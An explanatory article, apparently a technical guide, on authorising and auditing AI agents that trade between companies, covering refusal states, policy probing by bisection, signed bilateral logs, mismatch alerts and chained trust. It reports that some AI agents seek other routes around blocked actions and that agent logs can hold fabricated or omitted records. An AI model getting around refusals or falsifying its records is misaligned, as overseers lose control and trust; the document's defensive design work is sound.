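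An agent can reject a task at the start or after it has begun work, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*. The task then cannot restart, and anyone who sends it another message gets an error. *Life of a Task*, a page of A2A documentation, requires any follow-up to be a new task, which can belong to the same conversation. This rule does not prevent the manufacturer's agent from opening a new task with an identical order. The supplier therefore has to count refusals across tasks, because a retry limit for each task would have no effect.

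The authorization-required state suits orders that need a person's approval. Suppose the supplier offers the €12,000 order with delivery in seven days, and the manufacturer has agreed that such waits need its purchasing manager's consent. The exchange could then run as follows:

1. The supplier's agent moves the task to the authorization-required state, with a message that explains what is missing.
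2. The manufacturer's agent passes the request to the purchasing manager. If another agent gave it the work, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person.
3. The manager approves an exception for this exact order, and the manufacturer's approval system signs it.
4. The supplier's software verifies the signature and repeats the whole check, including both policies, the agents' status and the stock.
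5. The supplier accepts or refuses the order.

The pause in step 1 grants no permission, because nobody has approved anything yet. The A2A specification rules out treating the change of state as permission. Otherwise, the supplier's agent could authorise the manufacturer's purchase by pausing and resuming the task. In the second part of the same guide, Ghumare notes that a credential obtained during one pause must not be assumed to cover later messages on the same task. Ghumare also recommends sending credentials outside the chain of messages, because every agent in the chain could read credentials sent through it.

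A2A does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. According to AGNTCY, the specification leaves this to the agent's developers, the issuer of the credential or an extension. The two companies therefore have to agree on these points themselves, and the narrow exception described earlier, with exact terms and an expiry, would settle them. AGNTCY's software can send the approver's registered device a notification that identifies the calling agent, the called agent and the tool. AGNTCY suggests combining this with the A2A pause, so that the approver also sees the original objective. Without the objective, a manager who sees only "€12,000 of part 4471" has little basis for a decision.

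The pause also needs a time limit. If the supplier holds 300 parts while the manager is on holiday, other customers cannot buy them. The order's expiry time can serve as the limit. When it passes, the supplier rejects the task and releases the parts.

Real services do not always keep these states apart. Corti, which provides AI agents for healthcare, documents an example in *Task lifecycle*. One of its two interfaces shows clients "rejected" and "authorization required" as separate states, but the other reports both as "failed" and puts the explanation in a text message. A client that automatically retries failures would resubmit a rejected request, while one that discards failures would drop work that needed only a login. Corti also rejects a task when the customer has run out of credits, which the customer can fix. A company should therefore test which states its partner returns before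 writing retry rules.

### How much a refusal should reveal

A detailed reason for a refusal, such as "orders above €10,000 need seven days because we run one shift", helps an honest partner correct its order but also helps a dishonest one learn the policy.

AWS bases the detail it gives about a refusal partly on where the request came from. In 2021, it began to include in its error messages the type of policy that denied a request. AWS (2026) announced on 21 January that the messages would also contain the identifier of the exact policy. *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* explains that the caller gets this identifier only if the request comes from the same account or organisation as the policy. The message never includes the policy's text, so the caller needs separate permission to read it. The change is reaching AWS's services gradually.

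The manufacturer and the supplier can follow the same pattern. The manufacturer's gateway can report to its own agent that delivery must take at most five days, because both belong to the manufacturer. The supplier learns only that the manufacturer declined the offer, and perhaps which term needs to change.

If several types of policy deny a request, AWS's error message includes only one of them, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*. An administrator may fix that policy and then run into another denial. The same can happen with joint orders. A buyer who learns only that the €25,000 order exceeds the manufacturer's €20,000 limit might spend a day getting the limit raised, and then the supplier might refuse the order anyway.

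*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) studies how to give useful feedback without disclosing too much of a policy. Its framework, Know, uses decision diagrams (compact graphs of yes-or-no tests) and cost functions that control what the feedback reveals. For the parts order, the supplier could assign a low cost to revealing that a delivery date is too soon and a high cost to revealing anything about its capacity. The software would then choose the lowest-cost hint that still helps.

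Sometimes even the existence of an item is confidential. If a supplier makes a part for only one customer, any other buyer who receives the reply "you may not buy this part" learns that the part exists. For the equivalent case in A2A, Ghumare requires the reply for a task that the caller may not see to look the same as the reply for a task that does not exist. The drawback of applying this rule to parts is that an honest buyer who mistypes a part number cannot tell whether the problem is the number or the permission.

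Vague refusals can also weaken security. Xu and colleagues (2017) studied how system administrators deal with denied requests and found that many security misconfigurations came from trial and error. They argue that inadequate feedback is a basic cause. An employee at the supplier who cannot tell which rule blocked a valuable order may loosen several rules until it goes through. The supplier should therefore always give its own staff the full reason, even when it gives its partner only a code.

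### Finding a hidden limit from yes-or-no replies

Withholding the reason for a refusal does not keep the policy secret for long. Becker and Koleini (2011), in *Information leakage in Datalog-based trust management systems*, describe probing attacks, in which someone submits requests with credentials and learns confidential facts from the system's reactions. They found that most systems that combine a high-level policy language with credentials are vulnerable. Becker (2012), in *Information Flow in Trust Management Systems*, argues that such attacks can reveal any confidential fact in a policy.

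Suppose the manufacturer wants to find the supplier's €15,000 limit and assumes it is below €32,000. It asks for delivery in seven days, so that the delivery rule does not interfere, and searches by bisection, trying the middle of the remaining range each time.

| Request | Reply | Remaining range for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| €16,000 | Refuse | €0 to €16,000 |
| €8,000 | Permit | €8,000 to €16,000 |
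| €12,000 | Permit | €12,000 to €16,000 |
| €14,000 | Permit | €14,000 to €16,000 |
| €15,000 | Permit | €15,000 to €16,000 |

Five replies place the limit within €1,000. In general, if the range is R and the desired precision is p, the number of requests is:

n = ⌈log₂(R / p)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Finding the limit to the nearest euro takes at most 15 requests, and doubling the range adds only one more.

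Probing with real orders would be expensive, because the four permitted requests in the table would commit the manufacturer to €49,000 of parts. Requests for a quote are usually free, so a supplier that applies its policy to quotes reveals the same information without the manufacturer having to buy anything. Detailed denial codes also make probing cheaper. If the manufacturer insists on four-day delivery, the supplier's software returns "policy_conflict" for orders between €10,000 and €15,000 and "tool_policy_deny" above that. The manufacturer could then run the same search while buying only the €8,000 order.

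A rate limit slows bisection but does not stop it. If the supplier allows three quotes a day, the manufacturer can place the limit it is looking for within €1,000 on the second day and find the exact figure by the fifth. An honest manufacturer that needs 20 quotes a day could not work under that rate limit, so it is fairer to count only refused requests. The rate limit should apply to the whole company, because a separate allowance for each agent would give a partner with more agents more attempts. Staff can also look for sequences of refusals that ordinary purchasing would rarely produce, such as €15,500, €15,250 and €15,125, which would result from a search for the exact limit.

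Making the reasons coarser has a different effect:

| Reply to the €18,000 order | Further requests needed to place the limit within €1,000 | What an honest agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| "The limit is €15,000" | None | Correct the order at once |
| "The value is too high" | About five | Lower the value by trial and error |
| "Refused" | About five, if the agent already knows that the value is the problem | Guess whether to change the value, the delivery time or something else |

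Removing the exact figure from a refusal therefore gives a simple limit a little protection. Removing the name of the term helps more when several rules interact, because the prober has to work out which rule caused each refusal. An honest agent has the same difficulty, so the supplier loses orders and its sales desk gets more calls.

The need for secrecy depends on the harm disclosure would cause. Knowing the €15,000 limit does not let the manufacturer exceed it, so the supplier risks only a weaker position in negotiations. It could reasonably publish part of its policy, such as "agents may order up to €10,000 with delivery in four days", to avoid some failed requests. Secrecy matters more when the reply itself reveals a secret, as when a university's bulletin board accepts only admitted students. Becker and Koleini's procedure is useful for such policies. It checks whether someone with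 a given set of probes could learn a particular fact, although it applies to policies written in a logic language called Datalog.

### Retry rules for card payments

Card networks have dealt with refused requests between separate organisations for years. When a customer pays by card, the bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment, and the shop's software may try again. In April 2020, Visa introduced rules that sort declines into four categories. PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* describes the current version:

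| Visa category | Examples | Retries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bank will never approve | Stolen card, closed account | None |
| 2. The bank cannot approve at this time | Insufficient funds, system failure | 20 in 30 days |
| 3. The details are wrong | Expired card, wrong security code | 20 in 30 days, after getting new details where needed |
| 4. Generic | Any other reason | 20 in 30 days |

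Visa raised its retry limit from 15 to 20 in May 2025, according to Checkout.com's *When can I retry a declined transaction?*. It charges $0.10 within a country and $0.25 across borders for each retry that follows a category 1 decline or exceeds the limit. Mastercard allows 10 retries in 24 hours and 35 in 30 days. It also sends advice codes, some of which give a waiting time. For insufficient funds, the wait ranges from one hour to ten days. Two companies could copy this by adding a "retry after" field to their refusals.

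The first three categories correspond closely to stopping, waiting and changing the terms. Their history shows how hard it is to decide which refusals are final. Visa originally put several codes in category 1 that could describe a temporary problem, and shops lost sales because they were not allowed to retry. Visa's *Updates to Rules for Declined Transaction Resubmission* (2020) moved four of them to category 2, including one for transactions that would violate the law. In October 2025, Visa turned the code for "transaction not permitted to cardholder" into a general decline. It then announced that the code would mean "never approve" from 25 October 2026, as Checkout.com's *Changes to Visa response codes* (2026) reports. A manufacturer and a supplier should give their list of causes a version number and review it when refusals listed as final turn out to be temporary.

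Visa also discourages banks from giving vague reasons, with a fee based on how often each bank uses generic codes, according to TabaPay's *Visa Response Code Updates*. Without such pressure, the side that refuses has little reason to be precise, because the other side has to guess the cause. A supply contract could cap the share of refusals sent without a specific reason.

The card rules for counting retries would not transfer well, because both networks count repeated attempts for the same amount on the same card. During bisection, every request has a different amount, so this kind of counter would treat each one as new. The supplier needs two counters, one for identical orders and one for all refused orders from the same partner.

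Card networks can also impose rules and fees on everyone who uses them. The manufacturer and the supplier have no such authority above them, so their contract has to set out the consequences. A temporary block on the agent is probably more practical than a fee, because it takes effect without an invoice.

### Returning the refusal to the agent or ending the attempt

Once the manufacturer's software has the cause of a refusal, it can either pass that cause to the agent for use in a new plan or end the attempt. In a HackerNoon article, Windley argues for the first approach and demonstrates it with the agent product OpenClaw and Cedar, a policy language. The demonstration places an enforcement point just before each tool runs. If the policy denies an action, the tool does not run, and the agent receives a structured reply with the reason and, where appropriate, hints about what might be allowed.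 The agent then makes a new plan, in which it may choose a safer action, ask for clarification, seek approval or give up.

Replanning suits the €9,000 order that the supplier offered to deliver in nine days. The manufacturer's gateway returns the five-day delivery limit to the agent, which then asks the supplier for a faster option. Ending the attempt would leave the manufacturer without parts that the supplier might be able to deliver in time.

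The demonstration uses deliberately simple policies and shows only that the method works. It involves one set of policies, so its hints do not cross a company boundary. Between companies, the manufacturer's gateway can give hints freely to its own agent, but the supplier has to treat every hint as information that the manufacturer may store and combine with others. An agent that replans after each refusal can probe the supplier's policy without anyone intending it. It varies the value and the delivery time to find terms that pass, which leaves a log at the supplier much like one from a deliberate search.

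Ending the attempt is safer when no change of terms could help. A suspended agent should not replan, because its own organisation has decided that it should not act. An agent refused under an export ban should not replan either, because it might submit an order that hides the destination. For refusals like these, the gateway should close the order, notify a person and give the agent no hints.

AGNTCY notes that, in evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic, some AI agents look for another route to their goal when one is blocked. The agent therefore cannot be relied on to enforce the refusal or its own retry limit. The prompt should still include an instruction such as "try at most three times", but the manufacturer's gateway has to count the attempts and block the fourth. The gateway should also hold the credentials for the supplier's system, so that the agent cannot place an order without going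 through it.

The supplier should keep its own count, since it cannot verify that the manufacturer's gateway works. When the manufacturer reaches the limit, the supplier can refuse further requests for that part until a person there confirms that the agent is working properly. It should keep accepting orders for other parts if nothing else looks suspicious, because one badly configured agent could otherwise stop all trade between the two companies.

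## Recording the action on both sides and handling mismatch alerts

The manufacturer and the supplier each keep a log of what their agents do, and the two logs can disagree. Suppose the manufacturer's log shows that the supplier accepted a €9,000 order on Monday, while the supplier's log shows that it refused the order for lack of stock. The parts never arrive, a production line stops, and the manufacturer wants compensation. Each company's log supports its own case, and neither company can show that the other's log is wrong.

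### Why two private logs cannot settle a dispute

To make a log more convincing, companies often sign it and chain its entries. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. Agent Trust Infrastructure, by Nguyen and Husain, describes a log of this kind. Each entry records the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments, and the organisation signs it with its own key.

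Such a log helps the supplier detect tampering by anyone who doesn't have the key. It is much weaker evidence for the manufacturer, because the supplier has the key and could write a whole new chain, and the manufacturer doesn't countersign the entries. The log also covers only actions that the software allowed, so it would not include Monday's refusal.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a valid hash chain means a record is true. They made the software around a coding agent write 28 false records. Half left out a reply from the model, and half contained a sentence the model never wrote. The software's own hash chain verified on all 28, because nobody had changed the records after the software wrote them.

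Omissions are especially hard to detect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) compares a supplier that did only what its log shows with one that also accepted an order it never logged. The log is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the log alone which one is true. Zhao uses this to prove that signatures and hash chains on a company's own log cannot establish that all its actions complied with a policy.

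A record can be checked against a second one from an independent source. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the agent's messages, processes and file changes, then compared it with the agent software's own record. An entry found only in the ledger indicated an omission from the software's record, and an entry found only in the software's record indicated a fabrication or a change. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

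The manufacturer and the supplier can each use the other's record as the second record. But a neutral process produced the ledger in the experiment, whereas a trading partner has an interest in the outcome. If the two records differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The records are more useful if each company signs its statements and hands them over before any dispute begins.

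### The bilateral attestation draft

Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, proposes an exchange of this kind, to replace what the draft calls "my-log-versus-your-log" disputes. It has four moves:

1. *Signed request.* The manufacturer signs the order's terms and names the supplier as the intended recipient. The statement includes a digest (a hash of the request), a number that the manufacturer uses only once, the time and a period of validity. The manufacturer can't later deny having made this request on these terms.
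2. *Constraint check.* The supplier verifies the manufacturer's identity and checks the order against its own rules, at the point where the order would take effect.
3. *Signed outcome.* The supplier signs a statement that refers to the request by its digest. The statement records the result of each rule and one of eight outcomes, which include executed, denied, expired and escalated to a person.
4. *Acknowledgment.* Each company signs a receipt for the other's statement.

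This exchange would make the dispute over Monday's order much simpler, because the manufacturer would have a signed acceptance if the supplier had accepted the order, and the supplier would have the manufacturer's signed receipt for the refusal if it had refused.

Mih also makes it harder for the supplier to report only convenient results. The signed outcome must contain a digest of the full set of rules in force and a result for every rule (pass, fail or not evaluated). If the supplier has 12 rules and reports on 11, an auditor who obtains the rules can find the omission. The digest also prevents the supplier from claiming later that its limit that day was €8,000 when it was €15,000. However, a list of named rules and results reveals more than a denial code, so the supplier may want to show the manufacturer only part of it. Mih leaves the method for selective disclosure to a separate draft.

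An acknowledgment confirms only receipt, so a company that disputes the outcome has to say so in a later record linked to the first. Because the constraint check covers only the supplier's rules, the manufacturer has to check the final terms against its own policy before it signs the request. Otherwise it could acknowledge a purchase that its policy forbids.

Reid and colleagues note that signing a record commits a company to its account of an action but doesn't prove that the action happened. For example, a supplier can sign a record marked "executed" even if it shipped an empty box.

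To convince outsiders, the companies can register their statements with a transparency service, which keeps a log that others can check. The log shows that a statement existed at a given time and makes it hard for a company to show different versions to different people. Because the log could also reveal who trades with whom, Mih recommends publishing only commitments, such as hashes, instead of names and terms.

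The proposal is a single-author Internet-Draft dated 19 July 2026, which expires on 20 January 2027. It is not an IETF standard. It does not define the exact layout of messages (the wire format), so two companies that implemented it separately might be unable to read each other's statements. For now, companies can best use it as a checklist of what their own record format should contain.

### Refusals and incomplete exchanges

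Under Mih's proposal, a refusal counts as a completed exchange. The supplier signs the refusal and the rule it is based on, and the manufacturer acknowledges it. The supplier can then show an auditor that its check works. The manufacturer can show its own customers that it tried to get the parts, although a long series of acknowledged refusals also proves that its agent keeps making requests that aren't allowed.

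An exchange can also stop before the supplier has signed any decision. Mih distinguishes three such cases:

| Result | What happened | What the manufacturer should assume |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The supplier checked the order and declined it | The order will not proceed on these terms |
| delivery_unconfirmed | The manufacturer sent the request but can't confirm that it arrived | The supplier may not know about the order |
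| counterparty_timeout | The request arrived, but the supplier signed nothing before it expired | The supplier may have acted without signing |
| countersign_refused | The supplier received the request and refused to sign a record | The order's status is uncertain |

Only the first row describes a decision about the order. If the manufacturer's software recorded a timeout as a refusal, its agent might buy the parts elsewhere while the first supplier was already shipping them.

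In the other three cases, the manufacturer has a record with no match at the supplier. Mih calls this an orphan and recommends promptly registering it with the transparency service, marked with what went wrong. The registered record is evidence that the manufacturer tried to place the order, but not that the supplier agreed to anything. The companies can also send their messages through a relay, a third party that forwards them and signs delivery receipts.

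Some partners will not have software that can sign requests. Mih lets the supplier accept their unsigned requests if the supplier's policy explicitly allows this and the supplier marks the record as reduced assurance. A dishonest partner would prefer not to sign, so the supplier should allow this only for named partners and small orders. If a signed request doesn't match what the supplier received, the supplier must deny it, because the exception covers only partners that can't sign.

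### Records linked by hash in ADR 0008

Microsoft takes a different approach in ADR 0008. For the parts order, it would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer's agent creates a trace number and sends it with the request.
2. The manufacturer signs an attestation of the outgoing request.
3. The supplier computes its own hash of the request it received, so that it doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's trace number.
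4. The supplier signs its own attestation, which contains a hash of the manufacturer's attestation.

If both companies are honest and have the same request, their identifiers lead to the same order, so a difference signals a problem. The hash in the supplier's attestation also proves that the supplier wrote it after the manufacturer's attestation. Microsoft uses hashes to show the sequence of events and signatures to show authorship, so an auditor can check the sequence without trusting both companies' keys.

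| | Mih's draft | ADR 0008 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the request | One of eight values | No field |
| Rules in force | A digest, with a result for each rule | No field |
| Receipt for the other company's statement | Required from both | Not required |
| Where the records are | Each company holds the other's signed statements | Each company stores its own |
| Data format | Not fixed | Specifies fields, hashing and signatures |
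| Status | Individual draft | Proposed, with the software listed as follow-up work |

Microsoft's design stores each company's records separately, which keeps commercial data in-house. But the manufacturer's attestation of its request can't refer to the supplier's reply, because a hash can refer only to a record that already exists. The format allows a later attestation that refers to the reply, but Microsoft's steps don't require one. If the supplier then withholds its own attestation, the manufacturer has no signed evidence of the reply. Companies that use this design should add fields for the outcome and policy version, exchange complete attestations and acknowledge them.

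Microsoft also designed these records to help with Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging. Zhao says enforcement starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The August 2026 date in ADR 0008 is outdated. An agent that buys machine parts would probably not count as high-risk, so the manufacturer's main reason to keep these records is commercial.

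A third design needs a signature only from the organisation that receives the request. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol in which the supplier would sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in tests. The design would help a manufacturer that doesn't trust the vendor running its agent. It helps less in a dispute with the supplier, because the supplier writes the only record. Figuera acknowledges that no services have adopted the protocol, and that a log operator could leave receipts out of its search results without the owner noticing.

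### Six kinds of mismatch

With both companies' records available, software can compare them and raise a mismatch alert when the two sides' policies, policy versions, meanings or records disagree. "Mismatch alert" is a working term, not an established standard, so the companies have to decide how to handle each kind. For the parts order, the following rules are a reasonable start:

| Mismatch | Evidence | Tell at the manufacturer | Tell at the supplier | Hold the order? | Who may release it |
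|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring policy conflict | The same two rules block three orders in a month | Owner of the purchasing policy | Owner of the sales policy | Keep refusing the affected orders; let others continue | The company that relaxes its rule |
| Outdated policy version | The request cites version 6, but the supplier requires version 7 | Integration team | Integration team | Yes, until the software fetches version 7 | Software, if the order passes a fresh check |
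| Different meanings | The companies work out different delivery dates from the same order | Contract manager | Contract manager | Yes, with all other orders that use the term | Both contract managers |
| Different request contents | The supplier's hash of the request differs from the signed one | Security team | Security team | Refuse it | Nobody; the manufacturer must send a new request |
| Missing counterpart record | One company has a record and the other has none by an agreed deadline | Operations team | Operations team | Yes, including delivery and payment | Both operations teams, once they agree on the order's status |
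| Success on one side, refusal on the other | One record shows acceptance and the other a refusal | Purchasing manager | Sales manager | Yes, including delivery, payment and retries | Both managers |

The supplier's software can count refusals when a conflict recurs, and staff can use the denial numbers to find the cases. A single conflict needs only a refusal, but several with the same cause suggest that the two policies need attention.

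Request contents can differ because of an attack, a bug or just formatting. If one system writes the amount as 9000 and another as 9000.00, the hashes differ even though the order is the same. Microsoft therefore specifies the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a standard way of writing the data before hashing it. Mih requires the same scheme in any future version that fixes a wire format.

Two companies can interpret the same terms differently even when the hashes of their records match. Both records may contain "delivery within 5 days" even though one company counts calendar days and the other working days. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents send a structured acknowledgment of the terms before they commit. These acknowledgments will reveal the difference only if each includes the delivery date the company has calculated, instead of repeating "5 days". They would also have revealed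 the misunderstanding over "Priority 1" tickets if both sides had stated a response time.

A missing record doesn't show who is at fault. In Zhao's illustrative case, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Until another record shows which happened, the correct finding is "undecidable". The alert should tell staff what is missing without accusing anyone.

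An alert is most urgent when the two companies have recorded opposite outcomes, because each will act on its own version. The manufacturer may wait for parts that nobody is making, or reject a delivery it thinks the supplier declined to make. The companies should compare outcomes within minutes, because a comparison at the end of the month would be too late.

Holds can also cause harm, because a manufacturer that wants to delay a payment could trigger one by withholding a record. The contract should limit how long a hold lasts and specify what happens when it ends. If the supplier has not yet committed any parts, the order can lapse. If it has already delivered them, the case has to go to the two managers.

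### Correcting a mismatch without loosening a policy

An alert should never loosen either company's policy automatically, because it shows that the companies disagree but not which of them should change. If software responded to the recurring conflict over €12,000 orders by reducing the supplier's minimum delivery time from seven days to five, the manufacturer's agent could change the supplier's policy by sending the same order three times.

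Software may safely take steps that don't widen anyone's authority, such as holding the order, refusing it or fetching the current policy. Anything that permits more than before needs a decision by the company whose rule changes. For the disagreement over "5 days", the two companies could proceed as follows:

1. One person from each company takes the case. They exchange the signed records for the affected order and keep the rest of their logs private.
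2. They find the cause, which is that one system counts calendar days and the other working days.
3. They agree that "days" will mean calendar days in all orders from 14 December.
4. The supplier changes its software through its normal approval process. No agent can approve the change.
5. Both companies sign a correction record. It refers to the original records by hash and states the cause, the new definition, who approved it and when it starts. Neither company edits the original records.
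6. They run sample orders through both systems. If the delivery dates match, both contract managers release the hold.

The manufacturer's agent then resubmits the affected order with an explicit delivery date, and the software checks it against both policies again. If the companies can't agree on a definition, orders that depend on it stay on hold, but the companies can still trade by putting a calendar date in each order.

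The correction record also helps in later disputes. Without it, an auditor reading a November order would not know that "5 days" meant something different then.

### Settling disputes between organisations

Even with good records, organisations may disagree about who should pay when something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues warn of "symmetric claims", in which each organisation insists that its agent acted correctly. They recommend a contract that names an arbitrator, sets standards of evidence and allows a period for cancelling high-value commitments.

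One of their examples shows why records alone are not enough. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During a negotiation lasting several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

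A bilateral record would probably help the seller here, because it would contain the buyer's signature on the terms. The buyer could prove from its own records that it had lowered the limit, but the seller had no way to know. The contract therefore needs to say whether a seller can rely on an agent's signature after the buyer has reduced that agent's authority. A sensible rule is that the seller can rely on it until the buyer sends notice of the change. This gives the buyer a reason to send notices quickly and to recheck its own policy before signing.

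Reid and colleagues also suggest a clearance period, during which either company can still stop a transaction. For standard parts, the companies might allow one hour before the supplier packs the order. The period delays every order, including the great majority that nobody disputes, so it makes most sense for large or unusual orders.

Some disputes will be impossible to decide because a record is missing. Zhao recommends that, before anyone examines the evidence, the parties agree which records are required, who writes them and how disputes will be decided. A supply contract can set these terms and also say who bears the loss. For example, if the supplier was responsible for keeping the signed outcome and lost it in a storage failure, the contract could accept the manufacturer's account of the order. But that rule would be unfair if the manufacturer could destroy or withhold the same record,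 so each company should keep its own copy.

An incident can affect more than one order. If the supplier discovers that someone has taken over its sales agent, the manufacturer needs to know before it sends more orders or data. Reid and colleagues recommend that all participants agree on an incident response plan in advance and have a duty to share incident reports. The plan should give each company a contact who can suspend trading at any hour. It should also list the records both companies must preserve, because normal deletion schedules might otherwise remove evidence during the investigation.

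### How many alerts to expect

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when real mismatches are rare. Suppose the two companies' agents carry out 10,000 joint actions a day and 0.2% of them contain a real mismatch. A detector that catches 95% of the real mismatches and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions would produce about 19 correct alerts and 100 false ones a day.

| | Number of actions | Share flagged | Alerts |
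|---|---|---|---|
| Real mismatches | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Other actions | 9,980 | 1% | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | | about 119 |

Only 19 of the 119 alerts, or 16%, are real. If p is the share of actions with a real mismatch, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

Share of alerts that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Expecting most alerts from an accurate detector to be real is the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with showing how it affects security alerts. Security teams can face much worse odds than the two companies in this example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, 0.01% of them from true attacks.

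If each alert takes ten minutes to review, 119 alerts take almost 20 hours, which is more than two people can do in a working day. Reviewers who find that five out of six alerts are false may start closing them without checking. The detector also misses one real mismatch a day. The companies can find some of these missed mismatches later by comparing monthly totals for orders, deliveries and payments.

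Reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection. If the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the total falls to about 29 alerts, of which 19 are real. If detection instead rises from 95% to 100%, staff still get about 120 alerts.

### Reducing the load without hiding serious cases

The best way to reduce false alarms is to fix their causes. If 60 of the 100 false alarms come from records that arrive a few minutes late, a short waiting period would remove them and leave about 59 alerts in total. The waiting period should not apply to large orders or irreversible actions. A standard data format would remove false alarms caused by writing the same amount in different ways.

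The number of false alarms depends heavily on the details of the comparison rules. In an earlier test by Dai and colleagues, the rules flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because the last output of a run never reached the ledger. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, the rules flagged only one. They wrote some of those exceptions after reading the records, so the improvement partly reflects hindsight, but the later test with no false alarms used rules they had fixed beforehand. Two companies should try their rules on a few weeks of past orders, then check them on new orders before letting alerts put any orders on hold.

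Grouping related alerts also saves time. If the supplier publishes a new policy and 80 requests arrive with the old version, the integration team needs one case with all 80 orders attached. The group should show the total value and the largest order. Alerts about opposite outcomes or different request contents should always appear separately, because a large group could hide an attack.

Staff can then review the remaining alerts in order of risk. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tested five ways of ranking security alerts on eight datasets. Three put true alerts above false ones: ranking by high severity, by many alerts close together, and by several different types of alert close together. Ranking by how rare or how regular an alert type was did not do significantly better than chance. The three successful rankings are a useful guide for a first version,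 but mismatches between companies may follow other patterns. For the parts order, severity could depend on the order's value and on whether the supplier can still cancel it.

Suppressing alerts is riskier than ranking them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular case. Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they removed them, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions persist because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alert that would prompt a review.

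They also found that an attacker could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on file paths by choosing a suitable filename or location, without special privileges. The same problem could arise between companies. If the manufacturer suppresses alerts for orders with "test" in the comment field, anyone who can write a comment can avoid detection. An exclusion tied to a registered agent's signed identity is harder to misuse.

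Each exclusion should therefore cover one narrow cause, have a named owner and expire after a set time, such as 90 days. The software should keep recording the suppressed mismatches and show the owner their number and total value. Staff can review a small random sample each week to check whether the exclusion has started to hide real problems. If the two companies share a hold rule, neither should be able to exclude an alert from it without the other's agreement, because that would release orders that the other company expects the software to stop.

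On some days, staff will still get more alerts than they can review. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the load exceeds it. In the parts trade, the companies could pause agents that restock office supplies while staff deal with alerts about production parts. That delays some purchases, but it is safer than letting alerts expire unreviewed and releasing the affected orders.

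## Extending the check to three or more organisations

The supplier will probably hire a carrier to deliver the 300 parts, and the carrier may have its own agent, rules and records. The supplier has contracts with both the manufacturer and the carrier, but those two have never dealt with each other. Trust should not be transitive in mutual authorization, so the manufacturer should not automatically trust the carrier just because it trusts the supplier and the supplier trusts the carrier.

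### Why consent does not pass along the chain

Suppose the manufacturer lets the supplier use an engineer's phone number to arrange delivery, and the supplier's own policy lets it share delivery details with the carrier. If software combined the two permissions, the carrier would get the number even though the manufacturer had never decided whether it should. The supplier can't make that decision, because it may use the number but not pass it on. Likewise, the carrier has agreed to collect parts from the supplier, but not to follow the manufacturer's site rules or wait two hours at its gate.

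Transitive trust would also let the supplier connect the manufacturer to any company by signing a contract with that company. Established products avoid this. In Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts and computers, the largest unit of administration is a "forest". According to Microsoft's *How trust relationships work for forests in Active Directory*, if Forests 1 and 2 have a trust and Forests 2 and 3 have another, Forest 1 has no implicit trust with Forest 3.

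A subcontractor needs the manufacturer's permission only when it uses something the manufacturer controls, such as the engineer's number or a secure loading dock. If the carrier just unloads boxes where any delivery van may stop, the two existing contracts are enough. A designer can sometimes avoid the need for permission, for example by giving the carrier the front desk's public number instead of the engineer's.

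When an action needs permission from n organisations, the two-party rule extends to all of them:

Proceed(o, s) = ∧ᵢ [Permitsᵢ(o) ∧ Enabledᵢ ∧ Preᵢ(o, s)], for i = 1, …, n

When three or more organisations are involved, they must all check the same complete terms, because checking in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose a manufacturer wants delivery within five days, a supplier needs three days to prepare the parts, and a carrier needs three days to transport them. Any two of these companies can agree, but preparation and transport together take six days, which is longer than the manufacturer allows.

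### Microsoft's rule for chains

In ADR 0008, Microsoft makes trust between organisations bilateral by default and allows exceptions under three conditions:

- Both endpoints must consent. The supplier may introduce the manufacturer to the carrier but can't authorise the relationship.
- The chain may have at most two hops in the first version. The links from manufacturer to supplier and from supplier to carrier use up both, so a local courier that the carrier hires could not join.
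- The lowest trust level in the chain applies. If the manufacturer trusts the supplier at tier 2 and the supplier trusts the carrier at the less trusted tier 3, the manufacturer treats the carrier as tier 3.

By default, each link allows no introductions and has a depth of zero, so a company that keeps these settings doesn't extend trust to third parties. Both endpoints must also have matching records before an exception takes effect. The other two companies therefore must still decide whether to deal with each other, even though the supplier's introduction saves them the work of finding each other.

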